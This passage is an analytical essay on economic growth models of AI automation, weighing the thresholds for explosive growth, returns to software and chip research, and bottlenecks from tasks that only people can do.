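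The proof replaces capital and technology with two new variables, u = K^(1−α) and v = A^(1−φ). This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. For example, the rate of change of u is (1−α)K^(−α) times the rate of change of K, and the K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the formula for output. Leaving out depreciation for the moment,

du/dt = constant × v^p, where p = σ/(1−φ)

dv/dt = constant × u^q, where q = m/(1−α)

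Each variable now depends only on the other, and p × q is exactly the left-hand side of the condition. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that, once both variables are large, u^(q+1) is roughly proportional to v^(p+1). (The model's version gets there by differentiating the second equation.) Using this to eliminate u gives

dv/dt = constant × v^(q(p+1)/(q+1))

This is the feedback equation from the start, dX/dt = aX^φ, with a different exponent. The exponent is above 1 if q(p+1) > q+1, which simplifies to pq > 1. Depreciation subtracts a term proportional to u. This can delay the explosion but not prevent it, because the feedback eventually outgrows depreciation.

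The mistake in the 2019 proof did not affect the condition, but it led to an overestimate of how quickly growth accelerates. In the example with three exponents of ½ and σ = 1, the growth rate of capital rose at least as fast as the square root of the capital stock under the original equations. Under the corrected equations, it rises only with the sixth root.

### How much automation is enough?

Suppose machines do all the research (m = 1), a given improvement in technology raises output by the same percentage (σ = 1), and φ is −2.1, the pessimistic estimate that Davidson took from Bloom and colleagues. Then 1 − φ is 3.1, and the condition becomes

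α > 1 − 1/3.1 ≈ 0.68

If machines did all the research, they would also have to do about 68% of production tasks, roughly twice capital's present share of income. That threshold would rise to 84% if they did half the research, and to 97% if they did a tenth. Automating research while α stays at a third would not be enough, because the left-hand side of the condition would be only 0.48.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* contains the same figure of 0.68, but this is not independent support, because both calculations use the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. Erdil and Besiroglu use the figure to address a different question. They assume that machines can do everything and ask how weak the returns to copying them could be. They find that growth still explodes if doubling every machine raises output by only 60% (2^0.68 is about 1.6). The argument about copying factories therefore does not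 have to hold exactly, which answers the most obvious objection to an AK model.

The result depends on how technology enters the production function. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation multiplies the output of all other inputs by technology, so more machines can make up for a shortage of ideas. They show that if the economy needed ideas and machines in fixed proportions, the measured returns to research would be too low for an explosion.

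Technology also has to improve the machines. In the production function from the beginning, Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α), technology only makes workers more productive, so σ equals 1 − α. The two terms then cancel, and the condition becomes m > 1 − φ. With 1 − φ at 3.1, growth cannot explode no matter how many production tasks machines do. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to prefer σ = 1 in an automated economy: once labour no longer limits output, firms gain most from making machines better.

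Passing the threshold does not make growth fast. The table shows how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year when machines do all the research and φ is −2.1. The calculation leaves out depreciation and assumes the economy has already settled onto its accelerating path.

| Production tasks done by machines | Years from 5% to 30% growth | Technology rises by a factor of | Output rises by a factor of |
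|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 993 | 280 trillion | 10^46 |
| 80% | 196 | 290 | 1.5 billion |
| 90% | 116 | 17 | 250,000 |
| 100% | 85 | 6 | 9,300 |

At 70% automation, the model's singularity has no practical importance. Even full automation takes 85 years to raise growth from 5% a year to 30%, though it takes only eight or nine years if growth starts at 20%. A forecast of 30% growth this century therefore depends heavily on how quickly machines can copy themselves at the start, which the condition for a singularity does not determine.

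Reading α as a share of tasks also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. If the elasticity is below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth rates do not explode until machines can do every task, because the tasks still done by humans hold back output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect such "weak links" to make any acceleration slow.

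### Does the explosion follow trivially?

Samuel Hammond thinks these models assume their conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he calls the explosion a "trivial consequence" of the knife-edge in AK models. Once AI replaces all labour, production depends only on inputs that the economy can accumulate.

He is right that the deduction is short, but that is not a fault if the dispute is about the assumption. These are forecasts of what happens if AI can do nearly all work, and someone who doubts that it ever will can still accept the mathematics. The explosion is also not a knife-edge result, since with fully automated research it happens for any α above 0.68.

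Erdil and Besiroglu's best reply is that labour is the one major input that higher output does not increase. Cheap fusion power would be valuable, but firms can already buy more energy. On this view, electricity and computers failed to accelerate growth because people still had to do much of the work, and an AI that could replace those people would remove the main limit. This argument explains why the assumption that AI can replace workers matters so much, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

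Hammond also makes an objection that does not depend on the knife-edge. The 0.68 threshold relies on an estimated return to research of 0.32 (1/3.1), but Hammond expects this return to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. He points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each extra worker worth very little.

The comparison with Qatar is weak because the models add buildings and equipment along with the workers. The point about research is much stronger, since nobody has measured returns to research in an economy with billions of artificial researchers. How much a lower return would matter depends on the rest of the economy. If machines do all the research and production, and land has an exponent of 5%, the return could fall from 0.32 to just above 0.05 and growth would still explode. If machines do only 70% of production, a fall to 0.3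 would prevent the explosion. If research stopped producing anything, a fully automated economy would still grow for a long time by copying its machines, but its growth would not accelerate.

The third objection concerns demand. Hammond argues that people remain the final consumers, and that if capital owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. In the examples above, people consume 75% of output, so this problem does not arise. But if output grows by 30% a year and the population stays the same, each person has to consume nearly 14 times as much after a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that raising consumption per person this much is harder than feeding and housing 14 times as many people at the old standard, especially if AI cannot speed up research. They reply that bringing everyone up to the living standards of their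 country's richest residents would raise output enormously without new technology.

Output statistics might not record such a change well. Trammell argued in August 2026 that once self-replicating, general-purpose robots exist, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other. Using a growth model to predict explosive GDP growth therefore also requires assuming that the Y in its equations is what statistical offices measure, a premise that is rarely stated.

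### Premises and results

The models derive the linear relation between machines and output, the threshold of 0.68 and the singularity above it. They assume that machines can replace people, that firms and households keep building machines, and that the exponents stay constant as the economy changes.

The assumption about investment is more secure than it looks. People might save less as they get richer, but in an automated economy better technology also raises the return on saving. Suppose the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is ½, so that consumption grows at half the difference between the return on capital and people's discount rate. With a discount rate of 2% and a return of 62%, people choose to increase their consumption by 30% a year. Trammell and Korinek show that if technology keeps improving, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people's willingness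 to postpone consumption falls toward zero as they get richer.

Investment in research is less certain. An inventor earns a profit only until someone else makes a better version. If inventions come faster and faster, the profitable period shrinks towards zero, and private firms stop paying for research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model innovations that require one step by machines and another by people. Speeding up the machines' step makes the people's step less profitable, and Trammell and Korinek note that partly automating research in this model lowers growth. Governments could pay for research instead, but that would be a further assumption.

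Assuming constant exponents is more demanding when less of the work is automated. In the table, full automation requires φ to stay at −2.1 while technology improves sixfold. At 90% automation, φ has to stay there through a 17-fold improvement, and at 70% through an improvement of 280 trillion times, which no past data can justify. Aghion and colleagues also warn that AI may not change how hard ideas are to find. AI might remove a burden that comes from the limits of human memory, but if the easy discoveries are gone, it would have only the harder ones left to find, even if it is better at research than people are.

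In the abstract of their survey's September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek write that automating production alone would "robustly" and dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. In the earlier abstract, they wrote only that self-replicating capital "typically" speeds up growth. The stronger claim is about faster growth, not a singularity, and it has exceptions for economies that save almost nothing or whose machines copy themselves very slowly. The economy with 3.3% growth shows that the second exception is plausible, at least until technology improves.

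Trammell and Korinek do not describe the effect of automating research alone as robust. If machines took over research while people still limited production, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies that long-run technology growth would rise only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. Growth could still get a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock had been doubling about every ten months. The boost might also lead to machines that can do production work, which would make the effect permanent.

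If machines take over both production and research, Trammell and Korinek's models give a singularity in nearly every case. With φ at −2.1 and a land exponent of 0.05, machines would need to do only about 16% of research tasks to produce one. But this result depends on the semi-endogenous equation for ideas. If progress instead had the speed limit that Trammell considers in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, output would never become infinite.

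## Which side of the boundary do the estimates put AI research on?

The 68% threshold in the previous section comes from a model that treats all research as one activity and relies on an estimate for American research as a whole, most of which has nothing to do with computers. Computing has progressed much faster, and AI companies increasingly use AI to speed it up further. In their 2026 paper on innovation networks, Davidson and colleagues therefore model computing separately. With their numbers, growth becomes explosive once AI does as little as 13% of the work.

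### How software, chips and the rest of the economy feed one another

The model has three kinds of research. Software research improves AI systems, hardware research improves chips, and general research improves technology in the rest of the economy. All three draw on the same supply of AI work, which we can call effective compute:

effective compute = software × chip quality × number of chips

Doubling any of these doubles the number of AI workers an economy can run. Companies buy chips out of the economy's output, so the number of chips rises in proportion to it.

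If effective compute rises by 1% and AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research, research effort rises by fS%. If each 1% improvement in software makes the next one βS% harder, the extra effort eventually makes software fS/βS% better. Chip quality likewise improves by fH/βH%, where fH and βH are the corresponding values for hardware research.

Output rises too, for two reasons. AI does a share fY of workers' tasks in ordinary production, which adds fY%. General technology improves by fA/βA%, and the extra output also pays for more buildings and machines. That enlarges the gain by a factor of 1/(1 − α), where 1 − α is labour's share of income. Adding everything up gives the condition for explosive growth:

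fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

As in the one-sector model, each round of improvement is then larger than the one before.

Davidson and colleagues set βS at about 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1, and give labour 60% of income. If AI does the same share f of the tasks everywhere, the total is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or 7.54f. It passes 1 when f reaches about 13%.

| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Total | Share needed for an explosion |
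|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Ordinary production and general research | 1.54f | 65% |
| Software research only | f | 100% only reaches the boundary |

Without the two computing terms, the threshold is 65%, and the model is essentially the one from the previous section. If AI does all the general research, the condition gives 68% again, once we count the production tasks that ordinary machines already do. Adding only the software term lowers the 65% threshold to 39%, and adding only the hardware term lowers it to 15%, so the low thresholds depend mostly on βH.

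### Where the numbers come from

The value of 3.1 for general research is Bloom and colleagues' estimate from the previous section. It is very uncertain, but doubling it to 6.2 would raise the first threshold in the table only from 13% to 14%.

The hardware value matches the same researchers' data on computer chips. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times, and the number of researchers needed to double it rose 18-fold, which is about four doublings. Four divided by 21 is roughly 0.2.

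That is a good summary of the past, but the model applies it to a future in which AI replaces human engineers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to adjust for this in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They use r, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the work, r is 1/β, so growth accelerates when r is above 1.

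The estimate for chip technology starts from an r of 5, the same value as in the table. It falls to 3 because thinking is perhaps 60% of what goes into hardware research, and the rest is things like equipment. It then doubles to 6, since better chips also let companies train more capable AI, and drops to 4 because r should fall as the easy gains run out. The last adjustment is a cut of unspecified size, because experts expect today's kind of chip to approach its physical limits.

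None of these adjustments is unreasonable, but they rest more on judgement than on measurement. If r for hardware were 3, AI would have to do 18% of tasks across the whole economy, or a third of tasks in hardware research alone, for growth to explode. If r were 1, a pessimistic value, those shares would rise to 28% and 100%. The claim that growth can explode well before AI does most tasks therefore holds even when r is 1, provided AI is spread across the whole economy.

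Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three feedback loops in their note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They put the chance that each loop alone would make progress accelerate, once AI has fully automated it, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. In the chip production loop, robots build chip factories. Like the self-copying machines in the previous section, this loop starts at about 1, and any improvement in the robots pushes it higher.

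The estimated probability is 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82% for the first two and 96% for all three. The lower estimates make sense because the loops share weaknesses. For example, all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence didn't help much with research.

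These probabilities don't independently support the condition above, because the note adds up the values of r in the same way and draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, Halperin and Houlden. The note is also explicitly rough, and it leaves out regulation and anything else people might do to slow progress.

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues calibrated their six-year simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors.

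In the condition, software contributes 1 and the other sectors contribute 0.05 × 6.54, for a total of 1.33. Software alone would put the economy exactly on the boundary. The 5% in the other sectors moves it into explosive growth, mostly through chips.

That small contribution also makes the result less sensitive to βS than it looks. With it, growth explodes for any βS below about 1.5. Even if βS were 2, raising AI's share in the other sectors from 5% to 8% would be enough to make growth explode. The argument about software is therefore only part of the argument about AI research. A sceptic about the simulation would do better to question the hardware estimate, or whether AI can do all of software research. Bottlenecks might be another reason for doubt, though Davidson and colleagues find that they do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

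The six-year timing is much less secure than the prediction of an explosion, which doesn't depend on how fast technology is improving at the start. If software, chips and general technology all began by improving half as fast, the explosion would take about twice as long under the same equations.

### Software on its own

Forecasters focus so much on an explosion driven by software alone because a company can install better software on its existing chips in a day, while chip factories take years to build. Whether such an explosion happens depends on a single number that is very close to 1.

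Suppose AI does all the software research, the stock of chips is fixed, and software starts out doubling once a year. If βS is exactly 1, software keeps doubling every year. If βS is 0.8, software is 367 times as good after five years and reaches a singularity after 7.2 years. If βS is 1.25, it is 12 times as good after five years, and each doubling takes longer than the last. After two years, software on the three paths is 4, 5.1 and 3.3 times as good as at the start, respectively, so researchers could easily confuse one path with another.

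The best estimates are close to the boundary and have wide error margins. This is not a knife-edge condition in Solow's sense, because nobody needs βS to be exactly 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, compares several of these estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, Davidson and Houlden started from computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at both vision and language models. Tadepalli's own estimate combines several measures of AI efficiency.

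| Estimate | r | Range | βS implied by r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |

Four of the five central values are on the explosive side, but four of the five ranges include both sides. The exception is language models, which are also the closest match to the software in question. That gives the estimate some weight, though it is only one estimate from a short history. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 and, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, settled on a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for the limited supply of chips for experiments. Tadepalli lists their range as 1 to 4, apparently without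 that allowance. If so, the allowance alone moved the bottom of the range across the boundary.

Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is the ratio of two growth rates. The efficiency of AI software has risen about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, so efficiency has doubled slightly more often than the research workforce. But it is hard to tell which side of the boundary AI research is on, because the efficiency figure combines four sources that differ widely. One, which tracks the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, gives a 3.2-fold improvement each year and an r of 1.36. The lowest gives 9% a year and an r of 0.1.

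The lowest estimate deserves attention because it counts only improvements that help equally at any scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. In a software explosion, the stock of chips is by definition fixed, so progress that relied on ever larger training runs might slow down. If it did, the historical r would be too optimistic.

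The boundary also matters less for the speed of progress if companies keep adding chips. If the stock of Nvidia chips kept doubling every ten months, the rate given in the previous section, then with βS at 1.25, progress from fully automated software research would stop accelerating and settle into a doubling every two and a half months.

### Better workers or more of them

Tadepalli's more basic complaint about estimates of this kind is that the usual idea production function treats research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under this function, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

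Tadepalli therefore splits software progress in two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. With fixed chips and staff, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace of research. The same chips and the same number of AI workers have to cover more tasks if only capability improves.

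Tadepalli argues that the slower of the two, efficiency or capability, decides the outcome, so gains in capability cannot make up for efficiency that improves too slowly. By contrast, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat new capabilities as a reason to raise r well above what the efficiency data suggest. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Tadepalli counts doing a familiar task better as a gain in efficiency. But data on the cost of reaching a fixed score probably miss some gains of that sort, so the estimate of 1.07 may be too low.

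Tadepalli measures capability with data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Judging from how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the research that still needs people.

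This gives a return to capability of 3.45, far above the required 1. I put less weight on that number than on the efficiency figure, because it extrapolates from 96 tasks and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and in another 37% only the return to efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The outcome depends heavily on efficiency. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. At the central estimates, lowering the return to efficiency by about 6% is enough to cross the boundary.

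### What the events of 2026 can reveal

Fast progress alone does not show that AI research is on the explosive side. If βS is 1 and the number of human researchers grows 2.4-fold a year, software improves 2.4-fold a year without help from AI. To locate the boundary, economists need to know how much of the research AI does and how quickly the research gets harder.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

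An explosion would look something like that, but so would several other things. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the break came from releasing a backlog of ordinary human work. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

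Fitting two straight lines also cannot show whether the change was a one-off jump or a feedback loop, in which the slope would keep getting steeper. With less than a year of data after the break, a curve might fit just as well, which is the problem Li and colleagues described.

Loss is also not the same thing as technology in the growth model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. From 2023 to late 2025, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed while the models improved a great deal.

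Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and other curves, including hyperbolic ones that end in a singularity, to AI capability scores and compared how well they predicted held-back data. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. But a new training method can raise the speed of progress once without AI doing any of the research.

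The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On Epoch AI's capability index, the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Progress at each company was roughly steady before and after its jump. Nobody credited AI assistance for the 2024 jump, since coding agents were not yet good enough, so nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning. The data are sparse, but the pattern fits a one-time gain better than a feedback loop that keeps strengthening.

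Google DeepMind's experience is more direct evidence of how much of the research AI does. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But a month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

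Suppose, very crudely, that the other 12% is AI's share of software research. If research staff grows 2.4-fold a year and chips double every ten months, the equations imply that AI eventually makes software progress 17% faster if βS is 0.8, 13% faster if it is 1, and 10% faster if it is 1.25. No lab could reliably detect differences this small. The absence of a large speed-up is therefore evidence that AI's share is still small, but it is almost no evidence about which side of the boundary software research would be on if AI did all of it.

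Better evidence on AI's share may already exist inside AI companies. Tadepalli describes a project at Anthropic that sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but Anthropic published only the totals. The exponents are harder to estimate because efficiency, staff and computing power have grown together. To separate their effects, a company would have to let one change without the others.

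## How much depends on how easily machines replace people?

The 13% threshold in the previous section and the earlier 68% threshold both come from models in which machines can partly make up for a shortage of human work, however severe. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that their 13% figure depends on there being no bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. Such bottlenecks, if they exist, can prevent an explosion even when the returns to research are high.

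### A million machines and one worker

Economists usually study this with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on capital and labour, it is

Y = [½K^((ε−1)/ε) + ½L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two. As ε approaches 1, the formula turns into K^½ × L^½. This is the Cobb–Douglas function, the power-law form that most of the models so far have used.

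Suppose labour stays at 1 and capital rises from 1 to a million. If ε is 0.5, all the exponents are −1 and output is

1 / (½ × 1/1,000,000 + ½) ≈ 2

The machines' term is almost zero, but the workers' term is still ½, so no number of machines can raise output above 2. If ε is 1, output is the square root of a million, or 1,000. If ε is 2, output is (½ × 1,000 + ½)², or about 250,000.

| ε | Output with 10 units of capital | With a million | With unlimited capital |
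|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 3.4 | 7,700 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 250,000 | no limit |

So the common choice of ε = 1 is itself a boundary value. Below it, output has a ceiling and capital's share of income falls towards zero. Above it, capital's share rises towards 100% and output ends up proportional to capital, as in an AK model. (That does not guarantee growth. With ε at 1.1, each unit of capital eventually adds only 1/2,048 of a unit of output a year, which is too little to replace machines that wear out.)

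A threshold like 13% or 68% exists only if ε is exactly 1. If ε is lower, automating a fixed share of tasks never produces an explosion unless the share is 100%, as Aghion, Jones and Jones found. If ε is higher, almost any fixed share is eventually enough, as long as machines multiply faster than they wear out. The Cobb–Douglas function can still be a good approximation for a while if ε is close to 1, as the column for ten units of capital shows, but it is already wrong by more than a factor of two when ε is 0.3.

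Economists like the Cobb–Douglas function partly because it keeps labour's share of income constant, and that share has long been fairly stable in rich countries. But Trammell and Korinek point out that other values of ε can also produce a stable share if technology mainly makes workers more productive. They put today's elasticity between capital and labour at no more than 1.

### Products that improve slowly

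When some parts of an economy improve much faster than the rest, their products become cheap. People don't want unlimited amounts of these products, so most spending moves to the products that improve slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it.

Two economists who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report applied this argument to it. One of them, Dietrich Vollrath, focused on demand. Total productivity growth is an average across all products, weighted by how much people spend on each. If people want some of everything, the weight of the fast-improving products shrinks, and total growth falls towards the rate of the slowest-improving ones. Vollrath stressed that this has nothing to do with how research works or with knife-edge conditions.

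For example, suppose people spend half their income on each of two products, ε between the products is 0.5, and productivity rises by 30% a year in one and 1% a year in the other. Total growth starts at 15.5%, then falls to 7.4% after ten years, 3.2% after twenty and 1.6% after thirty. If productivity in the fast sector instead doubles every year, total growth starts at about 50% and falls to 4.1% after ten years. At that point people are richer than in the first case, but growth is slower.

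Under this argument, growth can be fast even if AI improves some products more than others. If productivity rose by at least 30% a year in everything people buy, total growth would be at least 30% too. The outcome depends on whether productivity lags in some product that people keep wanting.

The other reviewer was Benjamin Jones, who wrote the paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones. His *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* makes a related argument about bottlenecks in production. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent, so even progress like this adds little to total output. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up overall economic growth.

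The two sides also disagreed about how much output AI could add before bottlenecks stop it. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's income, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε))

when ε is below 1. Benjamin Jones calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson replied that it would quadruple, using an elasticity of ⅔. The formula does give 4 for that elasticity, and it gives Jones's 50% if the elasticity is about 0.37. So the whole disagreement comes down to one parameter.

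Growth cannot explode forever under either answer, but under Davidson's it can still be explosive in the forecaster's sense. Output that grows by 30% a year quadruples in just over five years. Davidson conceded that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI could provide only services, but he thought AI systems might by then be providing something else people value highly, such as much longer lives.

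Jones also objected that even when machines do a task entirely by themselves, adding more machines may not produce more of what the task is for. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Somebody would have to invent a faster way to travel. Research has similar limits, because testing a new theory may require a bigger particle collider. With such limits, automating a high share of tasks is not enough for explosive growth.

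### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Aghion, Jones and Jones turned Baumol's mechanism into an explanation of steady growth. In their model, machines and people never get better at any particular task, but each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. With ε below 1, growth settles at

growth rate = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year / (1 − ε)

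If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and ε is 0.5, growth is 2% a year. Automation raises output here because the economy has fewer human bottlenecks each year and the same workforce can concentrate on the ones that remain. After 500 years, machines do more than 99% of tasks, but growth is still 2% and labour's share of income is constant, because the last human tasks have become so valuable.

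This is a good counterexample to the claim that nearly complete automation must make growth explode, but it has the same weakness as the steady-growth models that Solow criticised. The share of tasks left to people, h, has to follow dh/dt = −0.01h, where the exponent on h is exactly 1. If the exponent is 0.9, growth reaches about 4% after 500 years, and machines take over everything after 1,000. If it is 1.1, growth is about 1.3% after 500 years. Nobody has given a reason why machines should take over exactly the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year.

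### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the pace of automation instead of assuming it. They used data on the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and on farming, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software over somewhat shorter periods. In their model, a person or a machine can do a task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The tasks are "weak links", meaning total output depends mainly on the ones the economy does worst.

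Jones and Tonetti did not estimate the elasticity between tasks but set it at 0.3, the average that a review of earlier studies found for capital and labour. Two more recent studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks can be no higher than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also replace workers by giving more tasks to machines. Their other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to computers, which should fall as computing power grows if the elasticity is below 1. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power.

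No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one at various dates. They call this measurement "heroic". By their figures, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks of 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

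These results depend heavily on the chatbot's answers. If the true rate of automation is half the measured rate, the lower limit on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. A lower elasticity matters less, because the gap is still at least 2.2 points with ε at 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then used these figures to simulate the future. Better machines raise output, some of the output funds research, and the new ideas make machines better and cheaper, so firms give them more tasks. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole, and in the other, as fast as they have in the computer industry.

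| Machines improve as in | Growth at the start (2020) | Growth later | If machines can eventually do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | 2.0% | 2.5% in 2075 | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years |
| The computer industry | 4.2% | Almost 10% in 2040 | Income becomes infinite just before 2060 |

In the first simulation, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be under constant growth. The second comes much closer to the explosive growth some people expect, but even there the explosion takes 40 years. Charles Jones (2026) explains the delay in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

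The date of 2060 also depends on the simulation's high initial growth rate, 4.2% in 2020. Jones and Tonetti give a rough one-equation version of the simulation, the feedback equation dX/dt = aX^φ with φ = 2.06. In this version, X reaches infinity in 23 years if growth starts at 4.2%, but in 47 years if it starts at 2%.

There is a knife-edge in this model too. Suppose there is always some task that only people can do, but the share of such tasks shrinks towards zero. The outcome then depends on a number Φ, which combines the returns to research with the effect of new ideas on machines and people. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

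growth of income per person = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. The computer simulation has a Φ of 2.06, far above the boundary. The business simulation has a Φ of 0.95, which with 1% population growth implies that income per person eventually grows by 19% a year. At 0.90 the figure would be 9%, and at 1 it would have no limit.

Under Jones and Tonetti's approximation, Φ would be exactly 1 if machines had been taking over 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%. A chatbot's labels cannot be precise enough to distinguish those rates, so we cannot tell from the calibration on past business data whether growth eventually explodes. The prediction of slow acceleration over the next few decades is much more robust, because growth paths on either side of Φ = 1 start out almost the same.

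Past business data may not be the right guide. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses Charles Jones's "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because of automation coming sooner than Jones considers.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, and call their effect "endogenous dampening". As AI workers become more plentiful, an extra 1% of them adds less and less to output, so the feedback weakens and growth slows. But they argue that AI can also take over new tasks. If it does so fast enough, the extra AI workers always have useful work to do, and growth becomes explosive again.

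How fast is fast enough? In a constant-elasticity economy where AI workers are equally good at all the tasks they can do, an extra 1% of them keeps adding the same percentage to output only if

growth rate of (tasks AI does / tasks people do) = (1 − ε) × growth rate of AI workers per person

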